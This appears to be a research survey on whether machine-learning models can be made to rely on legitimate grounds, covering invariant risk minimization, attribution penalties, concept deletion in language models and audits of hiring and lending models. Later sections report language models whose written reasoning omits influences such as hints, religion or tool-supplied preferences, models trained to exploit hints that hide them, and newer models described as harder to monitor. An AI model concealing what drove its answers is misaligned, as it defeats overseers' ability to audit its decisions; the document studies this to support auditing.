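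In Colored MNIST, whether IRM can reject colour depends on how the images are divided into environments. It could do so in the original experiment because colour matched the label more often in one training environment than in the other. If the same images had been shuffled and divided at random, colour would have matched the label about 85 percent of the time in both halves, and IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it. Now suppose the environments were two groups of annotators, one more careful than the other, so that shape was right 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other, while colour was right 85 percent of the time in both. Because only colour would be invariant, a model that followed the principle exactly would rely on that shortcut and ignore shape, and its accuracy would fall to 10 percent when the colours were reversed.

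Real datasets leave the same choice open. In Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. The screening study by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed that the risk of diabetes at a given age and body mass index differs by race. With race as the environment, that difference would be a reason for an invariance method to discard body mass index, which doctors accept as evidence. With states or years as the environments, the method might keep it. Nastl and Hardt note that each method of this kind assumes its own form of invariance, and that nobody can test the assumption. Stability also doesn't make a feature admissible, whichever environments are chosen. If sex predicted car accidents equally well in every country and every year, IRM would keep it, but a European insurer still could not use it to set a price.

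## Can training make a model rely on them?

Even after a team decides which grounds are legitimate, ordinary training may produce a model that uses others. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out when this happens with two yes-or-no features. In one of Li's examples, a stable feature matches the outcome 77.5 percent of the time in every setting, and a shortcut matches it 90 percent of the time in the training data. The trained model follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. If the shortcut matches the outcome only 35 percent of the time in a new setting, the model does worse than guessing, but at 85 percent it is still more accurate than a model that uses the stable feature. If the stable feature had always matched the outcome, training would have given the shortcut some weight, but never enough to change an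 answer.

So a team needs to intervene mainly when a shortcut works better than the legitimate grounds in training but is likely to work much worse later. Researchers have tried to stop models from using such shortcuts by penalizing relations that differ between environments, correcting the models' explanations, and deleting a concept from their internal representations.

### How many environments IRM needs

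Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study data with some stable features and d unstable ones, whose relation to the outcome varies between environments. For linear models, they prove that IRM finds the stable features if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer environments, the best solution to IRM's optimization problem uses unstable features.

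An invented example with two unstable features shows why. Half the patients are sick. Among them, the features average 2 and 1 in one hospital and 1 and 2 in another, with independent noise of variance 1. Among healthy patients, the averages are the negatives of these. Each feature has a different relation to the disease in the two hospitals, so IRM would reject it. But the sum of the two features has an average of 3 among sick patients in both hospitals, so IRM accepts the sum as invariant.

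Suppose there is also a stable feature that averages 1 among sick patients and −1 among healthy ones, with the same noise. A model is right 84 percent of the time using this feature alone, 98 percent using the sum alone, and 99 percent using both, so IRM selects the model that uses both. In a new hospital where both unstable features have reversed, that model is right about 7 percent of the time. A third training hospital where both unstable features averaged 1 would have exposed the problem, because the sum would have averaged 2 there.

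X-rays from different hospitals can differ in dozens of ways, such as contrast, cropping, markers and the patient's position. Each difference can require another environment, so adding one more hospital may not be enough, even if it is easy. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect unstable features to far outnumber environments in most real data. They also extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including risk extrapolation.

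Their result for nonlinear models, such as neural networks, is more pessimistic. They construct a model that uses only stable features on inputs close to the centre of a training environment and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs. With 100 unstable features, those other inputs can make up as few as four in a million training examples. The IRM penalty is then almost zero, and the model is hard to tell apart from the ideal one using the training data. But in an environment far from the training ones, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model in nearly every case. If the unstable features' correlations with the correct answer have reversed there, almost all of its answers can be wrong. Ruling out such models would require training environments that cover nearly the whole range of possible conditions, and with that coverage ordinary training would do about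 as well.

This theorem proves that the bad model exists and that its IRM penalty is very small, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) add in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on training environments that hardly overlap, which lets a model memorize what each one looks like.

### What the practical version of IRM misses

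Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem in IRMv1, the version of IRM that people use in practice. IRMv1 penalizes a model only if scaling all its predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, so a model can depend on a shortcut and still avoid the penalty.

The example simplifies Colored MNIST to two features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90 percent of the time. Colour matches it 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 75 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment. The models output a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means certainty that the digit is high. The table shows their outputs for an image whose shape suggests a high digit, and their losses (half the mean squared error).

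| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Losses in training | Loss after colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, solved exactly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, strongest penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The IRMv1 model depends on colour even more than the ordinarily trained model does. It is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree, and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in the average that the penalty measures, in both training environments. All three models' yes-or-no answers follow shape, so in this example the models differ only in confidence.

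Adding any number of environments in which colour matched the label more than 72 percent of the time would not change the model IRMv1 learns. Finite data also cause problems. In another example, with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the rates of agreement by about half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. No useful model was then exactly invariant, and the strongest penalty left only a model that always outputs zero.

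The failure was milder with real neural networks. On coloured digits with these rates of agreement, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training instead of worse, and on the original Colored MNIST it did clearly better. But Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's settings using accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments, the resulting model had a higher test loss than one that always outputs zero.

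### The benchmark record

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also emphasized the choice of settings in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), arguing that a method for new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They built the DomainBed benchmark to compare methods on equal terms, with seven datasets and three such rules. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best existing methods on every dataset.

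Later papers using DomainBed reported similar results for IRM. On five sets of photographs and drawings, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives an average accuracy of 63.3 percent for ordinary training and 61.6 percent for IRM. IRM was ahead on two of the five sets but 7 points behind on DomainNet, the largest in the benchmark. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives 21.1 percent for ordinary training and 21.5 percent for IRM, far below the 66.9 percent that Arjovsky and colleagues had reported. The paper's own method reached 59.9 percent, so a much higher score was possible on this task.

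The five image datasets have only four or six environments each. IRM would need more than that, by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, if the images differ in even a handful of unstable ways. The benchmark therefore fairly tests whether IRM helps on existing data, but it is a poor test of whether IRM could help with environments chosen for the purpose.

### IRM on text, with environments built for it

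Grunenwald and colleagues ran the second kind of test in 2026. Their models had to judge whether a book review was helpful, sort news articles by topic, and tell thrillers from romances by their plots. The researchers created shortcuts in three ways: the label produced the shortcut, a hidden confounder influenced both the label and the shortcut, or the researchers selected examples in which label and shortcut tended to agree. In the first version of the book task, they inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed completely in the test.

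IRM was more accurate in all nine combinations of task and shortcut when the shortcut reversed, and less accurate by a smaller margin under training conditions. The largest gain was on film plots with a shortcut that the label produced, where accuracy rose from 14.7 to 72.8 percent. If the shortcut either stayed as it was in training or reversed completely, IRM would have the higher average accuracy once reversals exceeded a threshold of 4 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the combination.

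One caveat to these results is that Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty's weight partly by accuracy on reversed data. They describe IRM as consistently better than ordinary training at every weight they tried. But in the table from that search, which averages over two strengths of shortcut, ordinary training beats IRM in all 12 comparisons that involve a hidden confounder. The evidence for IRM is stronger for the other two kinds of shortcut.

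They also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in a collection of 397,000 biographies. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99 percent of cases in one training environment, 80 percent in the other, and none in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43 to 79 percent. It helped most where the professions were hard to tell apart by other means. Accuracy rose from 35.0 to 83.6 percent for physicians and nurses, and from 8.4 to 47.1 percent for attorneys and paralegals, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

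#### Features that carry real meaning

Deciding how strongly to penalize a feature is harder when the model already has associations with it. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into some film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. A language model has probably learned associations with both names from other text.

| Method | Accuracy on reviews without an inserted name | With a fitting name | With a misleading name |
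|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

The strong penalty nearly removed the names' influence, but it also made the model less accurate on ordinary reviews. Average accuracy over the whole test fell from 73.9 to 70.4 percent. With a penalty weight of 10, average accuracy was 74.5 percent, but the model was still much more sensitive to misleading names than with the strong penalty.

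Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain when a penalty can remove a shortcut and leave a stable feature in place. In their simplest model, a feature drops out once the strength of the penalty passes

$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}$$

where a measures how well the feature predicts the outcome, γ how much its relation to the outcome varies between environments, and μ the amount of weight decay. Take μ = 0.1, a shortcut with a = 0.7 and γ = 1, and a stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. The shortcut drops out at a strength of 4.8 and the stable feature at 24, so any strength in between keeps only the feature the designer wants. But if the "stable" feature also varied somewhat, with γ = 0.6, it would drop out at 4, before the shortcut.

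Even within the useful range, the stable feature loses some weight. In this example, with inputs on a standard scale, its weight falls from 0.40 without a penalty to 0.26 when the shortcut disappears. Other penalties in the same analysis shrink a shortcut but never remove it. Wang and colleagues tested the theory on small networks, so the formula is a guide to what can go wrong in a large model rather than a way to set its penalty.

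#### What the built-in environments leave untested

In these text experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and divided the data so that only its strength varied. A hospital group that divides its records by site cannot be sure that its sites differ in this way. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov that compared natural and constructed divisions of data, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

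The experiments also kept the classes equally common everywhere. In the pneumonia data, the disease is more common in some hospitals than in others. When a model diagnoses a disease from its effects under those conditions, IRM pushes it towards a single rule, although each hospital needs its own. Finally, training the whole language model instead of only its last layer would give it more freedom to satisfy the penalty while keeping the shortcut, which is the danger in Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction.

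### Correcting explanations and correcting inputs

A designer with only one source of data can instead mark the irrelevant parts of each input and penalize the model if its explanations point to them, as Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017. Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether this method changes what a model does or only how its explanations look.

They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognize the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the right answer in 50, 80 or 95 percent of training images. In the main test it matched only by chance, or 10 percent of the time, because there were ten kinds of clothing. The researchers compared two ways to use an outline of the clothing. *Attribution penalties* penalize the model when its explanation falls outside the outline.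 *Masked inputs*, which Ying and colleagues also used, are extra training images that show only the clothing or only its surroundings.

| Method | Largest average gain in agreement with the outline | Largest average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalties | 14 points | 1.6 points |
| Masked inputs | Modest | 4.8 points |

For each method, the researchers used the penalty weight that gave the highest accuracy in the main test. This inflates the measured accuracy of every method, so the small gains from attribution penalties are probably not due to bad tuning. Nearly all the benefit of masked inputs came from the images that kept the clothing. Training the model to give uncertain predictions when the clothing was masked rarely helped.

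The reason for the difference is that an attribution describes how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and sensitivity to the clothing isn't the same as recognizing the clothing. Suppose a model's score is

$$s+10x_1-10x_2$$

where s is the shortcut and x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels on a shirt that always have the same brightness. The gradients have sizes 1, 10 and 10, so 95 percent of the attribution falls on the shirt. But the two pixels cancel, and the score depends only on the shortcut. An attribution penalty would hardly object to this model. If the designer blanks out the shortcut and asks for the right answer, the score is zero for every image, and training has to find something in the shirt that identifies it.

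Tests on partial images agree with this account. Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks only the clothing or only the shortcut, and found that training on images of the clothing alone had shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, at least for corner squares and for backgrounds strongly linked to the answer. Attribution penalties had smaller and less regular effects. In one case with corner squares, combining all the methods made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, and moved its explanations onto the clothing too. But the explanations became a worse guide to which pixels affected the network's answers, and had apparently shifted further than its behaviour had.

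Masking worked poorly against the tint because the tint also covers the clothing, so the model can still use the shortcut after the background is blanked out. Attribution penalties were more competitive there, but their gains were small and irregular. The same difficulty would arise with X-rays if one hospital's scanner produced higher contrast than another's, because contrast affects the whole image and masking one region wouldn't remove it.

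Even where the shortcut was easy to separate, the methods helped mainly when it was strong, because there was little to correct when it was weak or absent. Accuracy on images with the original shortcut often fell, as expected of a model that had stopped using it.

#### Whether better attribution penalties would help

Dembinsky and colleagues used a simple gradient, and other researchers have had more success with modified penalties. Ghitu and colleagues penalize the largest gradient in a region around each training example. They report about 20 percent fewer errors than earlier methods, or about 6 points higher accuracy on average. Annotations for a fifth of the training examples were enough. Their penalty limits how far the output can change when irrelevant features change by a moderate amount, so it comes closer to constraining behaviour than a penalty on the gradient at a single point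 does.

Younesian and colleagues penalized the share of the gradient that falls on irrelevant parts of a network of connected points. On one of their artificial two-class tasks, when tested without the shortcut, an ordinary model was right 53 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, and a penalized one was right 74 percent. But the penalized model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 points over five training runs, so the same penalty on the same data could produce a good model in one run and a nearly useless one in another. A designer who uses such penalties should train several models and test each without the shortcut.

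### Deleting a concept inside the model

Instead of changing the training data or the loss, a designer can look for the unwanted concept inside a trained model and remove it. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and single numbers in these lists rarely have a clear meaning. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few recognizable parts:

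$$x=b+\sum_i f_i v_i+\varepsilon$$

Each vᵢ is a direction that ideally represents one concept, such as a female pronoun, and fᵢ measures how strongly that concept is present. For any given text, most of the fᵢ are zero. b is a constant, and ε is what the autoencoder doesn't capture.

Their method, called SHIFT, then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output m would change if each feature were set to zero, that is, m(x | do(fᵢ = 0)) − m(x).
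2. Show a person the features with the largest effects, along with texts that activate them.
3. Set the features that the person considers irrelevant to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier with those features still at zero.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes this as refining the model's "causal path". "Causal" here refers to what influences the model's output. Step 1 can't show whether a feature influences the outcome in the world, so the person in step 3 has to judge that.

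Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so no comparison of environments could have separated gender from profession. The test used equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
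|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on the balanced data, which the designers were assumed not to have. The person who chose the features only had to recognize which ones were about gender, without anticipating the shortcut or marking every "she" in the text. Removing single neurons worked much less well, and accuracy on profession reached only 75.5 percent.

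The language model behind this classifier had only 70 million parameters. The autoencoders also left between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in its activations unexplained, and a shortcut in that remainder would not appear in any list of their features. Casademunt and colleagues later applied the idea during fine-tuning, and *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* aims to find the unwanted concepts without labels.

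#### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a simpler method on larger language models that screened job applicants. They gave the models the same résumés with different names. In a test without realistic details, an instruction not to discriminate was enough to make interview rates almost equal. When they added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the instruction not to discriminate. The models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

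To remove race, the researchers averaged the model's activations over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They then changed every activation v to

$$v'=v+(b-\langle v,u\rangle)\,u$$

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white applicants average 3 along this direction and Black applicants average 1, every applicant gets a 2, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Setting the position to zero instead damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Zero may lie far from any value that a model normally encounters, while the midpoint lies between values it has often seen.

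The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 percent for two models and by 1 to 3.7 percent for a third family. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 percent.

The edit also reduced the gap when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in other ways, such as prestige, but the researchers had found the race direction they deleted in separate, artificial texts, so the models were probably inferring race from the college. Removing names could not have prevented this.

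This is good evidence because it concerns decisions and not just activations. But it covers only two attributes in one kind of decision, and the method is not always so reliable. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompts were worded differently.

A difference between averages can also miss a concept. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1 and average zero in both groups, but are equal for one group and opposite for the other. The method then finds no direction to delete, yet a later layer could still recover the group by multiplying the two numbers. The method can delete too much as well. If a model represents nursing experience partly along the gender direction, because most nurses in its training text were women, removing that direction also removes some evidence of experience.

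### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Environments in which every shortcut varies and the legitimate relation does not | Too few environments, a shortcut of equal strength in all of them, or changes in how common the outcome is |
| Attribution penalties | Marks on the irrelevant parts of inputs | Explanations can change more than behaviour does |
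| Masked inputs | The same marks | Shortcuts spread over the relevant parts too |
| Deleting a concept | Access to the model's activations, and either labelled examples of the concept or a person who can recognize it | Concepts that the method doesn't find, or that overlap with legitimate ones |

The best method depends mostly on the form the shortcut takes. A metal token in the corner of an X-ray is easy to mask, and a hospital that masks it doesn't need data from elsewhere. If the shortcut is a scanner's overall contrast, it is better to collect images from many scanners, preferably ones whose patients have similar rates of disease. Too many words in a biography reveal gender to mark them all by hand, but a language model is likely to represent gender in a form that someone can find and delete.

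An employer that rents a language model from another company usually has no access to the model's activations, so it can only instruct the model not to discriminate or require the supplier to edit it. Such instructions failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests.

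## Can anyone check which grounds a model used?

A supplier that edits race out of a language model, or an employer that tells the model to ignore race, still needs to find out whether race affects the decisions. A regulator, or a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination, needs to find out too. They can examine attributions, the model's decisions on altered inputs, the reasoning it writes out, or its activations. All four methods are better at showing that a model uses a forbidden ground than at showing that it uses none.

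### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An attribution's *plausibility* is how well it matches what people think the model should use, and its *fidelity* is how well it matches what the model does use. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. An attribution that highlights the token has high fidelity but low plausibility. One that highlights the lungs would be more plausible but have low fidelity. A radiologist who approves explanations because they look sensible will accept the attribution that highlights the lungs and reject the accurate one.

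Researchers can estimate an explanation's fidelity by altering the parts of an image it scores highest and checking whether the output changes more than when they alter other parts. Dembinsky and colleagues used such a test and warn that it measures sensitivity to one kind of alteration, such as replacing pixels with an average colour. An explanation that correctly identifies a shortcut passes the test, so high fidelity does not show that the model uses the right evidence.

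Attributions are also easy to manipulate. Ghitu and colleagues cite research in which two images that looked the same to a person received opposite importance scores. Developers can change the scores without changing any prediction, so an inspector shouldn't rely on explanations the developer selected.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know it is there. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognize dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding it to images of other classes switched the network's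 answer more than 85 percent of the time.

Attributions highlighted the tag and the stripes on images that contained them. But a person who doesn't suspect a tag may inspect only images without one, and the explanations for those images gave no clear warning. The methods worked poorly on the blur even when the researchers knew about it.

The attributions also highlighted features the networks didn't use. On the dog pictures, simple gradients matched the tag's location with a score of 0.71 (1 is a perfect match) for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it.

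The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
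| Attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. Only people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the defective classifier. Attributions had some effect, since people without a warning gave a sound classifier a 4 and the defective one a 3, but a middling rating would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a model.

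*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect even unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. In both papers, researchers could compare a model that used a shortcut with one that didn't, but an auditor usually has only the model being inspected.

### Why a high attribution can be uninformative

Two popular attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, score each feature by comparing the model's output for one input with its output for a baseline, such as the average of the training data. Both are *complete*, meaning that the features' scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. Both are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

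These properties cause a problem, even though they sound desirable. In an invented example, three lenders use models in which income makes a separate contribution to an applicant's score. In all three, the contribution is 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.7 at the applicant's income of 50,000, so the attribution for income is always 0.5. But the contribution rises steadily in the first model, peaks at 40,000 and is falling at 50,000 in the second, and is flat from 40,000 upwards in the third. Earning slightly more would help the applicant with the first lender, hurt them with the second and make no difference with the third.

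Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose an auditor uses a feature's attribution to decide whether the model is sensitive to changes in that feature near a given input. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a model that is, and specificity the chance of clearing a model that is not, each in the worst case. For any complete and linear method,

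$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the region the auditor cares about, and the models must be flexible enough to behave in many different ways there. Neural networks usually are. Linear models are not, and attributions describe them correctly.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions work on the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

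Correlated features also make it harder to check which grounds a model used. If two features carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate one mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it isn't stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" here means that the ranking leaves no pair of features unordered. An auditor who has ranked a model's features may therefore have to start again when the company retrains it.

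Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and then querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect 92 percent of the time if the auditor varies only one feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so a watermark made of ten pixels would require roughly 20,000.

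### Changing one feature and watching the decision

A *paired test* changes only the suspect feature and checks whether the decision changes. The experiment with Black-sounding and white-sounding names on résumés was a paired test of human employers. An auditor can run thousands of pairs through a model without access to its internals.

Suppose the auditor changes the name on 3,000 applications and no decision changes. If the true rate of change were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

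$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.000998$$

so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the name changes fewer than 0.1 percent of decisions. That is strong evidence, but it isn't zero. A company that processes a million applications a year could still be making almost 1,000 decisions that depend on the name.

The bound covers only applications like those in the test. If the model uses race only for a kind of applicant who turns up once in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74 percent chance of containing none. The context given in the prompts also matters. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, gaps in interview rates appeared with realistic prompts but not with simple ones.

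The bound also requires the edit to change only the suspect feature, which is hard to achieve in text. Changing a first name to suggest a different race can change the age or class it suggests too. An edit may still leave proxies for the feature in place, such as mentions of religious holidays.

When some decisions do change, the auditor has to rule out chance. Suppose that in 2,500 pairs the model approves only the man's version 60 times and only the woman's version 30 times. If the name made no difference, each of these 90 changes would be equally likely to favor the man or the woman, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about two of every 1,000 audits. This calculation is called *McNemar's test*. An auditor who tests 50 features needs stronger evidence, because one of them could easily look suspicious by chance. The usual correction would require a probability below one in 1,000,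 and this result would not meet that threshold.

McNemar's test misses effects that cancel out. A firm that hires the men who pass a test and the women who fail it would produce equal numbers of changes in both directions. Counting all the changes would expose the firm, but language models can also give different answers to the same question. The auditor should therefore submit some identical applications twice to see how often decisions change without any edit.

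*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated this kind of search. A language model reads 30 applications, proposes features that might matter and writes paired versions of each application. The researchers use McNemar's test, corrected for the number of features, to find which features change the tested model's decisions, and keep those the model rarely cites as a reason. They tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

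In six of the models, the search found 22 unstated gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic ones, all in favour of minority groups. In hiring, most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. The search also found features that nobody had asked about, such as a formal tone in loan applications, which made two models approve more loans. A separate quality check discarded 42 percent of the proposed features because the edits used to test them also changed something else, and some flawed edits may have passed the check.

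The researchers tested what the search misses by giving a model secret instructions to favour or penalize certain features. The search found 34 of the 40 biases. It cannot find a bias that the first language model doesn't propose.

### The reasoning a model writes out

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. An auditor can read it, but Arcuschin and colleagues found that it can omit things that influenced the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs of applications in which its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one application and tolerable in the other.

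A more common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites the best-known results, from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Models that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

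Those figures were low, but Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason described such influences much more reliably than other models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports that reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely so.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models mentioned the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Scores also depend on the scoring method. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 percent when a language model judged its reasoning and 98.9 percent under a procedure that began by searching for keywords. Such percentages are therefore a poor basis for a legal threshold.

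How often models mentioned a hint depended heavily on its type, from 79.4 percent of the time for a leaked answer key to 53.9 percent for an expert's opinion and 35.5 percent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. On a rough keyword count, models mentioned hints about 87.5 percent of the time in their reasoning but 28.6 percent in their final answers. A rejected applicant who receives only the final answer would therefore miss most of these mentions.

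In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's political or ethical preferences, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. Every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring its answer when the information came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them state it more often. Hiring systems that open applicants' files with tools may have the same problem, although the experiment tested users' preferences, not applicants' characteristics.

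There is also evidence in favour of stated reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asks a second model to predict what the first will decide in a similar case, with and without the first model's explanation. The value of the explanation is

$$\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}$$

and explanations did improve the predictions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes the cases, which are real records. One patient may be paired with another who differs only in having a higher genetic risk of diabetes, for instance. These results are compatible with the omissions that other researchers found. An explanation that names nine of ten influences will help people predict a model's decisions, even if the tenth is religion.

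A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its stated reasoning produced its answer. *RFEval* (2026) inserted mistaken reasoning and checked whether the answer followed it. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, it found no reliable link between a model's accuracy and how closely its answers followed its reasoning.

The newest models may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, and less faithful reasoning in some scenarios. The model is also better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests,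 but less of it in its more powerful models.

Davies and Bearman think no single test is enough, because written reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may reach its answer first and then write a justification, which researchers can detect by giving it hints. It may need the written steps to compute its answer even though the words don't describe the computation, which researchers can test by changing or removing steps. Or it may encode information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text should make the answers worse. None of the three companies publishes a full set of such tests.

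### Intervening on the activations

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for a forbidden ground in them, but finding one there doesn't by itself prove that the model used it to decide. For example, a model that reads application letters may represent the writer's gender because gender helps it interpret pronouns, without using gender to choose whom to interview.

An intervention provides better evidence. The auditor changes the model's representation of gender, leaves the application as it is and runs the rest of the computation. If the decision changes, it depended on something in that part of the activations. So Karvonen and Marks's edits are evidence that representations of race and gender were driving the gaps in interview rates. The method can also catch the use of proxies that an edit to the applicant's name would miss.

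The auditor still has to show that the altered part represents gender and little else, and that the altered activations resemble ones the model normally produces. Small changes help with both, and so does checking that unrelated decisions stay the same.

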